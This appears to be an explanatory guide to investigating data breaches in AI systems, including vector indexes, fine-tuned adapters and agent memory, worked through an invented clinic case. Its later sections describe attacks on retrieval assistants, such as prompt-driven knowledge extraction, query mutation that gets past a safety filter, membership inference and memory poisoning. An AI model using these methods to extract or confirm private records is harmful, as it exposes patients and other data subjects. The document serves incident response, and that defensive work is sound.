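# Investigating a data breach when the data has passed through an AI model, a retrieval index or an agent's memory

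## What a breach of an AI system can expose

A data breach is unauthorized access to information that an organization holds. When an attacker copies a database or a folder, the investigator's main task is to list the files taken and the people whose records were in them. This list is incomplete when the breached system is built on a large language model (a program that learns from text to predict, and so write, more text), because the system holds the same records in other forms. A clinic's letters may also exist as rows of numbers in a search index, as small changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and as notes that an AI agent wrote for later use. Established forensic procedures can handle evidence that changes quickly or is spread across many machines. They offer much less guidance on model weights, fine-tuning data, prompts and retrieved text, as Dehghantanha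 and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.

In November 2026 Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, warned its customers about a breach at Fireworks AI, an AI supplier. According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), the attackers accessed chat transcripts for fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, and most of the transcripts could be read but not attributed to anyone.

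A breach is harder to investigate when the attacker takes something other than text. In a fictional example, an attacker breaches a clinic network whose patients write to an AI assistant. One patient has written, "My hands have been shaking since the lithium dose went up. Should I skip tonight's?" That message can take three paths through the system.

### Into a vector index

A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text in its prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

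To index documents, a system first cuts them into chunks, which are passages it embeds and retrieves as single units. OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference page for the company's hosted index, gives a default of up to 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of one), with consecutive chunks overlapping by 400 tokens. Most of a long letter therefore appears in two chunks, so an investigator can't treat the number of stolen chunks as the number of stolen letters. The lithium message is short enough to fit in one chunk.

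An embedding model then turns the chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. One of the embedding models that OpenAI sells returns 1,536 numbers by default. At 4 bytes each that comes to 6,144 bytes, whether the chunk was one line or a full page. A common measure of how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ lie is cosine similarity,

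$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

The vector index is a database of embeddings that finds the stored texts closest in meaning to a query. If a nurse asks which patients report tremor on lithium, the embedding model converts the question into an embedding, the index finds the nearest stored embeddings, and the software pastes the matching chunks of text into the prompt. The language model needs words, so the original text must be stored somewhere the software can fetch it. Where it is stored greatly affects what a thief gets.

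The original text is often stored right beside the embeddings. Chroma's *Storage Layout* describes how version 0.5.0 of the open-source vector database arranges its files on a single server. The text of every document goes into a file called chroma.sqlite3, and the embeddings go into a separate subdirectory for each collection in the same parent folder. That file also contains an index for keyword search and a log of every addition and change, with the text and its embedding together in each row. Anyone who copies the parent folder has the lithium message word for word. Hosted services can keep originals too. When a customer adds a file to OpenAI's service, the system automatically chunks, embeds and indexes it, and OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes the resulting entries as backed by a file object.

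Other designs put the embeddings on one machine and the text on another. This is safer, but the embeddings remain sensitive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a vector reveals meaning even when the source text isn't stored with it, and that access controls on the text don't protect the vector. It recommends giving the vector store its own permissions and network isolation, and separately securing the table that maps each vector to its source document. The main worry is embedding inversion, which reconstructs the original text, or something close to it, from its embedding.

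### Into a model's weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, often private, set of data. A clinic might do it so that draft replies sound like its own staff. The training program feeds in the lithium message and has the model predict each token from the tokens before it. It scores the predictions with a loss,

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

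where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each one. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. Afterwards the model finds the patient's wording a little more probable than it did before. No row or file inside the model corresponds to the patient, because the message's effect is spread across many weights and mixed with the effect of every other example.

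Many organizations fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and stores the weight changes in a small file called an adapter. For a block of weights $W$, LoRA learns two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model runs with $W+BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with an inner dimension of 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. An attacker can download the adapter quickly but needs a copy of the base model to run it, which is easy to get if the base model is public.

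The adapter file contains no messages as such, but copies of them are often stored nearby. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, includes raw data, prepared data, partly prepared data and training checkpoints (intermediate saves of the model). An intruder on the training machine may therefore have the plain text. If the intruder took only the adapter, the harder question is how much of the text can be recovered from its weights.

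Staeves and colleagues judge that investigators can obtain the model files with established techniques, but need new ones to determine whether a model has memorized particular content. A model has memorized a training text if it assigns the text a higher probability than the text's predictability can explain. Some tools explain a model's outputs, but the uncertainty of their results has not been quantified, so the results are hard to defend in court. Two kinds of test address memorization more directly. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and extraction gets the model to output text it memorized.

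### Into an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a calendar or a messaging system, over many steps. Agent memory is the notes, summaries and past interactions that the agent stores and reads back in later sessions. After the exchange about lithium, the clinic's assistant might save the note "On lithium. Tremor since dose increase. Has stopped taking it."

The last sentence of that note is wrong, because the patient asked about skipping one dose. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) observes that even an authorized summarizer can turn a tentative remark into an apparent fact. A stolen note can therefore expose information that is sensitive, false, or both, and an investigator who treats it as a copy of the message will misreport what the attacker learned.

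What is stored alongside the note depends on the product. Agents may retrieve verbatim text, summaries or files they wrote earlier, according to *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, by comparing disk images from before and after each action. OpenClaw keeps daily notes as plain text files and can also build a small database that holds the notes in chunks, with their embeddings. It keeps full transcripts of conversations and tool use in the same hidden directory. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from its list of sessions, but the file stays on the disk. This is called soft deletion, which means marking a record as deleted so that searches skip it while its data remains.

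One patient message can remain in an AI system as a transcript, a note, a chunk of the note and an embedding of that chunk. Deleting the conversation may not remove any of them.

### Copying, asking and writing

What an attacker learned depends on the form of the data and on what the attacker could do with the system. Bodea and colleagues found that few works on RAG privacy specify which form of leakage they protect against, but an investigator has to specify which form occurred.

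An attacker who has copied files can work on them for as long as they like, without rate limits, and the victim's logs do not record any of it. The attacker can run copied embeddings through one inversion tool after another. A copied adapter lets the attacker see the exact probabilities that the model gives to each word, which a chat window normally hides.

An attacker who could only ask questions sees only what the assistant includes in its replies. Those replies can still expose a lot, since retrieval puts private text into the prompt and the model may repeat it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who queries a clinic's medical assistant to find out whether a diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient. The paper classifies attackers by their access to the system's internals and by what they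 already know of its data. Prior knowledge matters because a former colleague who knows the patient's name and suspects a diagnosis may need only one well-chosen question, while a stranger has to guess what to ask. Every question passes through the clinic's own system, however, which will have a record of it if logging was on.

An attacker who could also write to the system poses a different problem, because the assistant's later answers and the evidence itself may no longer be genuine. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes leaking a knowledge base through queries from poisoning it by adding or altering entries. Some intruders can both read and write. In February 2026, an AI agent run by the security firm CodeWall gained both kinds of access to the database behind McKinsey's assistant Lilli, as summarized in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

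In systems with agent memory, a user may be able to write to memory just by asking questions. Lin and colleagues list several ways content can enter memory, including automatic conversation summaries, which are saved without an instruction from anyone. They cite an attack called MINJA that planted lasting malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone. If a user's account has no write permission, that is only weak evidence that the user wrote nothing to memory.

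### The clinic's breach

In the invented case, the attacker had some access to all three stores.

| Store | What it holds | What the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| Vector index | 40,000 live and 3,000 soft-deleted patient messages, each message one chunk, each embedding 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes | A shell on the index server for nine days. The clinic stored only the vectors there |
| LoRA adapter | Weight changes for a 7-billion-parameter model, from training on 10,000 of the messages | One download of the adapter |
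| Agent memory | Notes on 1,200 patients | Use of the assistant's chat |

A shell is command-line access to a machine, which lets an intruder read and copy whatever the compromised account can read. The evidence for the index is flow logs, which record how much data passed between machines but not its content. They show 66 MB leaving the server. The vectors in the full index total about 264 MB (43,000 embeddings of 6,144 bytes each). The evidence for the adapter is the storage system's download log.

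This attacker copied files and asked questions. The attacker may also have added or changed data, since the chat may have produced new notes and the shell may have allowed changes to the index.

Exposed records are all the records the attacker could have reached, whether or not their text can be recovered. Assuming the shell could read the whole index, 43,000 messages were exposed, including 3,000 that the clinic's staff may believe are gone. The adapter gave the attacker a second route to 10,000 of those messages, but this does not raise the total. The investigator has to report the 1,200 patients with notes separately, because a count of people cannot be added to a count of messages, and many of the same people may have written the messages.

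Recoverable records are the exposed records whose content a stated method can reconstruct or confirm. Their number depends on the method, since a technique that recovers the topic of a message will succeed on more records than one that has to recover the patient's name and dose. Confirmation counts even if the model never outputs any of the message. An attacker who already has the lithium message from another source, and establishes that the clinic trained on it, has learned that its writer is probably a patient there.

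If the clinic reports only the exposed count, it may tell thousands of people that a stranger has read their messages when no known method could recover them. Reporting only the recoverable count understates the breach, and that count can go out of date. The attacker still has the files, so a better inversion method next year would raise the recoverable count without any new breach.

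## Preserving the evidence before it changes

After the theft, the clinic's data stores keep changing as the assistant saves new notes, the index rewrites its files in the background, and log systems discard old entries. The attacker's copy stays the same, so every later estimate of what the attacker could recover depends on tests against the stores as they were at the time of the theft. The investigator therefore has to copy the stores early.

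Responders have little settled procedure to follow. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked playbooks for AI incidents third among the most cost-effective projects in the field. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer a procedure, but they call it a first scaffold, not a validated standard, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

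### Access decides what an investigator can collect

The procedure starts with what the investigator can access. With white-box access, the investigator has the model's weights, its training data and the software that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployed system, including logs, prompts, retrieval stores and records of an agent's actions, but not the base model's weights or training data. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and timing.

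Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can link the behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can use its logs and retrieval store to reconstruct part of what happened, with medium confidence. A regulator who has only the outputs can show that the assistant misbehaved but not why, and then learns that the provider has updated the model.

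Few investigators fit neatly into one level of access, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. The clinic has its adapter and the 10,000 messages used to train it, but probably not the base model's training data. Recording the access to each store is therefore better than giving the whole case one level.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

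| Order | Evidence | How it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the working state of the graphics chips that run the model | New work overwrites it within or between requests. Recovery usually needs tools installed before the incident |
| 2 | The context window: the full prompt, with instructions and retrieved text | It vanishes with the request unless the serving software logs it |
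| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a capture already running will catch them |
| 4 | Host memory: the serving and agent software's state in RAM | A memory image can save it, but current tools read AI software's data poorly |
| 5 | Serving logs | They are usually recoverable if logging was on |
| 6 | The vector index and its documents | They are recoverable but keep changing |
| 7 | Agent memory and records of the agent's actions | They survive where the software saves them |
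| 8 | Model weights and checkpoints | They are stable, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the record of how it produced the model | They are the most stable, but usually stay with the developer |

The rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. By the time a clinic discovers a nine-day intrusion, the sources in the top three rows will hold almost nothing from it unless someone was recording them.

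A language model's key-value cache holds intermediate results for text it has already processed. Some services move these caches to ordinary memory or persistent storage, according to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), and OpenAI may keep encrypted ones on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. An organization that runs its own model should check for saved caches before restarting the server.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get. The most volatile evidence exists only if someone set up recording beforehand, and the most durable usually belongs to the model's developer. This problem is less severe in a data theft when the victim did its own fine-tuning. The clinic already has the training messages, which show whose records could be in the adapter. It lacks evidence higher in the table, because its flow logs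 don't show which records left the index server.

The responder also needs to adjust the order to the system. The order puts the vector index ahead of agent memory, but an assistant that saves notes after every conversation may change its memory faster than a clinic adds messages to its index. In that case the responder should copy the memory first.

### Containment steps that destroy evidence

Some sensible responses to a breach erase the evidence of it. If the clinic rebuilds its index from the source documents, the new index will lack the 3,000 soft-deleted messages, and the investigator may be unable to show that an attacker could have stolen them.

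Databases can also destroy evidence automatically through compaction, the routine rewriting of files to drop deleted records. *Optimizer*, a documentation page for the widely used vector database Qdrant, explains that records are at first only marked as deleted. Any later rebuild of a segment, one of the blocks of files that hold the records, removes them permanently. One trigger for a rebuild is the share of deleted records in a segment, with the threshold set at 20% in the sample configuration.

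Suppose the clinic's index were a single Qdrant segment. The 3,000 deleted messages make up 7% of the 43,000, so this trigger would not cause Qdrant to remove them. If worried staff then deleted another 6,000 messages, the share would rise to 21%, and Qdrant would rebuild the segment without any of the 9,000 deleted messages. A change to the index's settings can also force a rebuild, whatever the share of deleted messages.

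Setting Qdrant's optimization threads to 0 turns off rebuilds. But Qdrant applies the defaults in its configuration file only when it creates a collection (a named set of records), so editing that file would not protect a breached collection. The responder has to change the setting on the collection itself, preferably after copying the files.

Keyword search indexes can also retain deleted data. Lucene, the search library described in Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*, keeps the bytes of deleted documents until it merges the segments that hold them. Until then it also keeps words that appeared only in those documents, which could include a patient's name.

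Other containment steps need the same caution:

- Clearing the assistant's memory also removes any notes that the attacker planted through the chat. Taking the assistant offline stops new notes and keeps the old ones.
- Retraining the adapter without the exposed messages may overwrite the file that the attacker downloaded, which the investigator needs for testing.
- Switching off a breached server wipes its memory, while disconnecting it from the network shuts out the intruder and leaves the memory intact.

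### Where to look

The known stores rarely hold the only copies of the data. To help investigators find the others, Staeves and colleagues built the Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC), a catalogue that sorts traces into seven stages. They advise searching every stage, whichever one the crime took place in.

| Stage | Traces that matter in a data breach |
|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, audits, monitoring records, backups, version history |
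| Data acquisition | Raw records, storage access logs, copies held by data suppliers |
| Data preparation | Cleaned and half-cleaned datasets, files at labeling contractors |
| Model development | Adapters, checkpoints, the base model, training settings |
| Model integration | Prompt templates, input filters, the code that retrieves text |
| Deployment | Packaged copies of the model, configuration files, access keys |
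| Use | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, vector databases, memory files, caches, billing logs |

Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with the governance records, which can be read without AI expertise and often help to date other findings. They would leave the model until last, because no reliable method exists for analyzing it. This order applies only to examining the evidence, so the responder should still copy the volatile stores before reading any policies.

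The catalogue was tested on one case, a US investigation of a crash involving an Uber automated test car. It had a place for all 30 AI-related traces in the case file, but that test gives little evidence of how well it covers vector indexes or agent memory. FALC also leaves out the retirement of systems and data, so the clinic should add deletion logs and backup expiry records to its search. These may show when staff deleted the 3,000 messages and whether older copies survive.

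### How to copy each store

Preserving a vector index requires copying its raw files and metadata tables and exporting its records through the database's API (the interface other programs use). The export is easy to read but omits deleted records, which the raw files may still hold. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from a Chroma database. The API returned none of them, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. Chroma marks deletions in a separate SQLite database, so an investigator needs both files to tell deleted records from live ones. Copying the whole SQLite file is best because deleted rows can remain in its unused space.

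Built-in snapshot tools are convenient but incomplete. According to Qdrant's *Snapshots*, a collection snapshot covers one machine, so a collection spread over four machines needs four snapshots. Snapshots also omit aliases, the alternative names applications may use to look up the collection. By default, Qdrant writes the snapshot and its temporary files to the local disk, so the responder should image the disk first. Qdrant also gives existing data priority over the snapshot by default, so restoring into a new collection leaves it empty, which an investigator could mistake for lost evidence.

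For a fine-tuned model, the investigator should identify exactly which version of the adapter the attacker downloaded, because a later training run may have saved a different file under the same name. Testing the adapter with a different release of the base model would give misleading results, so the investigator should preserve the adapter together with the base model, the numerical precision at which it ran, the training settings and any checkpoints.

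The responder should preserve the earlier contents of an agent's memory as well as the current ones, using backups and earlier versions of each file. Gruber and Hilgert found that session transcripts were the richest source in OpenClaw because they include the agent's reasoning. OpenClaw also keeps uploaded images and voice notes in one folder and a file of access keys in another. The responder should save a copy of the key file before replacing the keys, to establish which other services the attacker could have entered. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden, so an export from a commercial assistant may be incomplete.

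Investigators can easily forget to preserve prompts and settings. The system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the number of chunks retrieved per question determine how much private text an attacker could have extracted through the chat. The investigator needs the prompt and settings that were in use during the intrusion, which may differ from the current ones.

### Chain of custody for a store that keeps changing

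Chain of custody is the record of who handled a piece of evidence and what they did with it. Investigators usually compute a cryptographic hash of each file when they copy it. This short fingerprint changes if any byte of the file changes, so a matching hash later shows that the copy is intact.

Hashing works well for an adapter, which should never change. The hash of a live index describes only one moment. A copy made an hour later may have a different hash because a background job rewrote a file, even if no patient's message changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend versioned snapshots with timestamps, though they consider custody of changing stores an unsolved problem. Hashing each record separately also helps, because an investigator can then show which records differ between two copies.

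A hash can't show that the data was genuine when the investigator copied it, because the clinic's intruder may have altered the index before then. Evidence sealed at the time of the events would be stronger. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that captures each agent run in a tamper-evident package that an investigator can replay, but it can't seal runs from before it was installed.

### What to request from a provider

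Investigators should ask outside companies to preserve data at once, because those companies' deletion schedules keep running. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. A customer who discovers an intrusion 28 days after it began may have two days to save the earliest entries. OpenAI keeps hosted vector stores until the customer deletes them, then removes them from its servers 30 days later. A customer who has deleted one should ask immediately whether OpenAI can still recover it.

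Some customers have arranged for the provider to keep less data. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company doesn't retain prompts or responses after processing a request, so investigators can't obtain them from OpenAI. But hosted vector stores, uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs may still hold the customer's data.

Investigators should first ask the provider to preserve logs, usage and billing records, and access records for the customer's stores. They should also ask which exact model versions served the customer, when any of them changed, and whether the provider will delay retiring them. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, no standard procedure obliges a provider to agree. Billing records are worth requesting even if the provider refuses everything else, because Staeves and colleagues note that they may be the only evidence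 when investigators cannot access the model.

It is harder to prove which model was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model version attestation" for the missing ability to tie what a system did at a given time to the exact model, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions behind it, in a form others could check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model being served is the one its safety documents describe.

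A model's name is weak evidence of which version was running. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, and only two of nine companies publish a list matching such names to dated versions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's routine operations also break the link between name and version, even when no one acts dishonestly. A better system is practical. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an investigator who noted the hash can return to the same model.

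In other cases, the investigator has to record as much as possible. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) defines a served model by its family, checkpoint, numerical precision, decoding and serving settings, and API behavior, which is a good list of what to record.

On the first day, the investigator should also save a batch of the model's answers to fixed prompts. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in hosted models, describes a statistical test that compares two sets of answers to judge whether they came from the same model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. Identifying the model this way requires a trusted copy of its weights. For a closed model, the customer can only compare new answers with its own earlier ones, which may show that the model has changed but not which version is now running.

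Another host may still offer a model version after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. The other host's copy may run with different filters or numerical precision, so investigators should record where they ran each test.

### The order applied to the clinic

1. Disconnect the index server from the network but leave it running. Take the assistant offline without clearing its memory.
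2. Suspend index rebuilds, scheduled retraining and automatic log deletion.
3. Send preservation requests to every outside provider, and write down who can reach which store.
4. Capture the index server's memory, then copy the flow logs, the storage system's download log and any chat logs.
5. Copy the notes on the 1,200 patients, with transcripts, databases and backups.
6. Image the index server's disk, then export the index through its API. The raw files should hold 43,000 embeddings and the export 40,000. If the raw files hold fewer, a rebuild may already have removed deleted messages.
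7. Copy the adapter version named in the download log, the base model, the checkpoints, the 10,000 training messages, and the prompts and settings in force during the nine days.
8. Hash each item as soon as it is copied, store the originals read-only, and run every test on duplicates.

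## Working out what the attacker reached

An investigator can use permissions, traffic and logs to list the exposed records before testing any model, and the list determines which records need testing. The clinic's total of 43,000 exposed messages is based on the assumption that the intruder's account could read the index files, so the investigator first checks the permissions on the preserved disk image. If the account could read them, the total remains 43,000 even if the intruder copied only a few messages.

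### Copied files

Traffic can help to show how many messages the intruder copied. The largest number of vectors that could fit in the 66 MB that left the clinic's index server is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{V}{d\,b},$$

where $V$ is the number of bytes sent, $d$ is how many numbers each embedding contains, and $b$ is how many bytes each number takes up. With $d=1{,}536$ and $b=4$, a vector takes 6,144 bytes, so 66 MB is about 10,750 vectors, a quarter of the index. A hurried investigator might conclude that three quarters of the messages never left the server.

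That conclusion depends on $b$, which the attacker could choose. Someone with a shell for nine days had time to round each number to one byte before sending it, which would reduce the whole index to 66 MB.

| Format of each number | Bytes per vector | Vectors that fit in 66 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal text, about 11 characters | 16,896 | About 3,900 (9% of the index) |
| 4 bytes, as in the clinic's index | 6,144 | About 10,750 (25%) |
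| 2 bytes | 3,072 | About 21,500 (50%) |
| 1 byte | 1,536 | About 43,000 (all) |
| 1 bit | 192 | All, using only about 8 MB |

Rounding a vector loses some detail, and how much text the rounded vector still reveals depends on the inversion method. Some vector databases routinely keep copies of their vectors rounded to one byte per number to speed up searches, and an intruder could take those.

Traffic volume therefore gives an upper limit on the loss only for an assumed encoding. The clinic can report that the attacker copied at most about 10,750 vectors if each number was sent as 4 bytes, but it has to add that the same traffic could have carried the entire index in a more compact encoding.

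Other evidence may settle the encoding. The disk image may contain a deleted temporary file, a conversion script or the shell's command history, and the index's settings will show whether one-byte copies already existed. The total in the flow logs also suggests one-byte encoding, because it matches the size of the full index at one byte per number. Someone copying 4-byte vectors had no obvious reason to stop at a quarter of the index, unless it was in four equal files. The match is only approximate, because flow logs also count packet headers and the server's ordinary traffic. The investigator should compare the nine days with a normal period, and check that the logs cover every route out of the server, including backups.

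The adapter is simpler to assess. If the number of bytes in the download log matches the adapter's file size, the attacker has the whole file. The exposed records are then all the messages listed in the training manifest, which records the exact data and version used to train each model. For the clinic's adapter, that is 10,000 messages.

### Drawing out a knowledge base with questions

An attacker can collect much of an index through the chat without opening the files. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) explains that malicious queries usually combine text that steers the search toward certain chunks with a command telling the model to repeat whatever the search found. One such query yields only a few chunks, so the attacker uses each answer to write a query that finds different ones.

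Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, automated this without using a second language model to write the queries. Their program sends a starting text with a command to copy out the retrieved passages, then saves any passages it hasn't seen before. It takes a stolen passage and swaps words until the embedding of the altered text $T$ is far from the embeddings already tried. In symbols, it looks for a $T$ that lowers

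$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\cos\big(\text{embed}(T),e\big),$$

where $E$ holds the embeddings of the stolen passage and of the queries already made from it. The altered text becomes the next query and tends to land in an unexplored part of the index. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the target uses, because distances measured with another model worked well enough.

The researchers attacked five test systems, each with 1,000 documents. On three of them, 2,000 queries recovered between 68.5% and 79.3% of the documents. On the other two, 1,000 queries recovered 92.1% and 96.9%. Getting half of a collection took between 208 and 997 queries. They counted a document as recovered if the stolen text scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. That is a loose standard for medical records, since a message could pass with the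 drug's name or the dose missing.

An attacker can still extract data when a filter blocks some of these queries. When Coşğun and colleagues added a safety model to screen both questions and answers, it blocked 40.8% of the queries to one system, but the attack still recovered 50.7% of that system's documents. This attack adds the same command to every query, so an investigator who finds one blocked request can search the logs for other queries containing that command.

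Other attacks use no suspicious wording. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks ordinary questions and turns the answers into a graph of facts. If the graph shows a treatment for two illnesses but not for a third, the program asks about the third. With 1,000 questions, it got the target systems to retrieve 66.8% of their documents on average, across four collections and four language models. On a sample of patients' conversations with doctors, the share ranged from 65.4% to 80.7%. A detector that judged each question's intent flagged 1.07% of the questions, so reading the clinic's chat log for strange requests could miss the whole attack.

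These percentages don't carry over to the clinic, which has 40,000 live messages, while each test collection had 1,000 documents. If the clinic's assistant retrieves 5 chunks per question, an attacker needs at least 8,000 questions to see every live message. A few hundred questions could still expose a lot of data. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an attack on a healthcare dataset exposed about 5% of the entities, such as people or conditions, after 50 queries and more than 27% after 250.

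What the attacker reached also depends on the model, because a chunk can enter the prompt without appearing in the answer. In *LeakDojo* (2026), the same attack on the same collection of emails had a cumulative success of 88.3% with Gemini-3-flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. A different attack reached 64.4% against DeepSeek-V3, so a model that resisted one kind of request may still have leaked its retrieved text to another.

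### Listing the chunks that the questions retrieved

If the system logged the identifier of every chunk it retrieved, the investigator doesn't need to estimate anything from published attacks. Text that never entered a prompt during the attacker's sessions could not have reached the attacker through the retrieval system. For $Q$ questions, with $R(q_t)$ the set of chunks retrieved for question $q_t$, the exposed set is

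$$E_{\text{chat}}=\bigcup_{t=1}^{Q}R(q_t).$$

The investigator collects the chunk identifiers from the log, removes repeats and looks up the patient behind each one. The resulting count of patients is exact if the log is complete and the investigator has found all the attacker's accounts. Some systems fetch many chunks and discard most before writing the prompt, so the count should include only those that reached the prompt. Comparing the saved answers with these chunks shows how much of their text the model disclosed, word for word or in paraphrase.

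Even without identifiers, the number of questions limits how much the attacker could have reached, because $Q$ questions that each retrieve $k$ chunks expose at most $Qk$ chunks. If the attacker had asked the clinic's assistant 2,000 questions and each had retrieved 5 chunks, the questions would have exposed at most 10,000 of the 40,000 live messages. The attacker could not have reached the 3,000 soft-deleted messages this way, because searches skip them.

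Repeats bring the number down. If each question retrieved 5 messages at random, the expected number of different messages would be

$$40{,}000\left(1-\left(1-\frac{5}{40{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000}\right)\approx 8{,}850.$$

Real questions cluster around a few topics, so they usually retrieve many of the same documents. In tests by Yao and colleagues, 1,000 questions that each retrieved 10 documents filled 10,000 places in prompts with only about 670 different documents on average, partly because each collection was small. Since a careful attacker can avoid repeats, the clinic should use 10,000 as the upper limit on the documents reached and treat any lower number as an estimate.

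When the log has the questions but not the chunk identifiers, the investigator can run the questions again. This gives an exact answer only if nothing that affects the search has changed. Suppose the lithium message was the fifth and last result for one of the attacker's questions, and the next day another patient wrote about tremor in similar words. When the investigator repeats the question, the new message may take fifth place, so the list would leave out the lithium message and include one that didn't exist during the breach. Deletions cause errors too, because another message moves up to fill each gap.

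Software changes can matter even more. When Yao and colleagues replaced the embedding model in their test systems, the share of documents their attack reached rose by 27.1 percentage points on one collection and fell by 7.9 on another. Many systems also have a language model rewrite each question before the search, and it may word the same question differently the second time.

The best replay uses a copy of the index from the time of the breach, with the same embedding model and settings. If only a later copy exists, the investigator can retrieve 20 chunks per question instead of the live system's 5, to reduce the chance that the list misses a message. If some sessions have logged identifiers, replaying those first will show how often the replay finds the right chunks.

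| What survives | What the clinic can conclude |
|---|---|
| Chunk identifiers for every question | The exact set of messages that entered the prompts |
| The questions, and a copy of the index from that time | A close estimate of the set |
| The questions, and an index that has since changed | A rough estimate, with errors in both directions |
| Only the number of questions | An upper limit of $Qk$ messages, but not which ones |
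| Nothing | Any of the 40,000 live messages could have been retrieved |

At the clinic, any messages exposed through the chat are already among the 43,000, but they still need a separate list because the attacker may have read them in plain words.

### Confirming that a document is present

Some attackers already have a document, such as the lithium message, and only want to know whether the system holds it. Checking for it is membership inference applied to a retrieval system instead of a model's training data.

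Confirming a guess is easy when the system returns its similarity scores. The attacker submits the whole guessed message, and a score of almost exactly 1 means that the same text is in the index. The clinic stores each message as one chunk, so the match would be especially clear. The intruder with the shell could have run the same comparison on the server. *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, a risk description from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, gives the example of embedding the sentence "Company A to acquire Company B" and probing a company's store to find out whether people there are discussing a secret takeover. Each result takes only a few bytes, so the 66 MB limits how many vectors the attacker copied but not how many guesses the attacker confirmed.

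Chat assistants usually hide the scores, but their answers can give the same information. When the index contains the material, answers tend to be more accurate and more consistent with it, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, exploited this with five questions per document. A language model reads the document and writes questions about its beginning, middle and end, and the attacker puts a short summary in front of each one to steer the search. A second program checks whether any sentence in each answer follows logically from the document. The score is

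$$S(D)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(h_i-r_i\big),$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the document supports a sentence in answer $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the assistant replied that it didn't know. A high score suggests that the document $D$ is in the index.

The most useful measure of such a test is the share of documents in the index that it detects (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags a fixed share of documents outside the index (the false-positive rate). At a false-positive rate of 1%, Nguyen and colleagues detected between 30.6% and 90.6% of the documents in the index, depending on the collection and the language model.

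A positive result is more reliable when a larger share of the messages the attacker tests are in the index. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 messages and only 10 are in the index. At the best rate, 90.6%, the test finds about 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so more than half of its positive results are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 are in the index, it finds about 453 and wrongly flags about 5.

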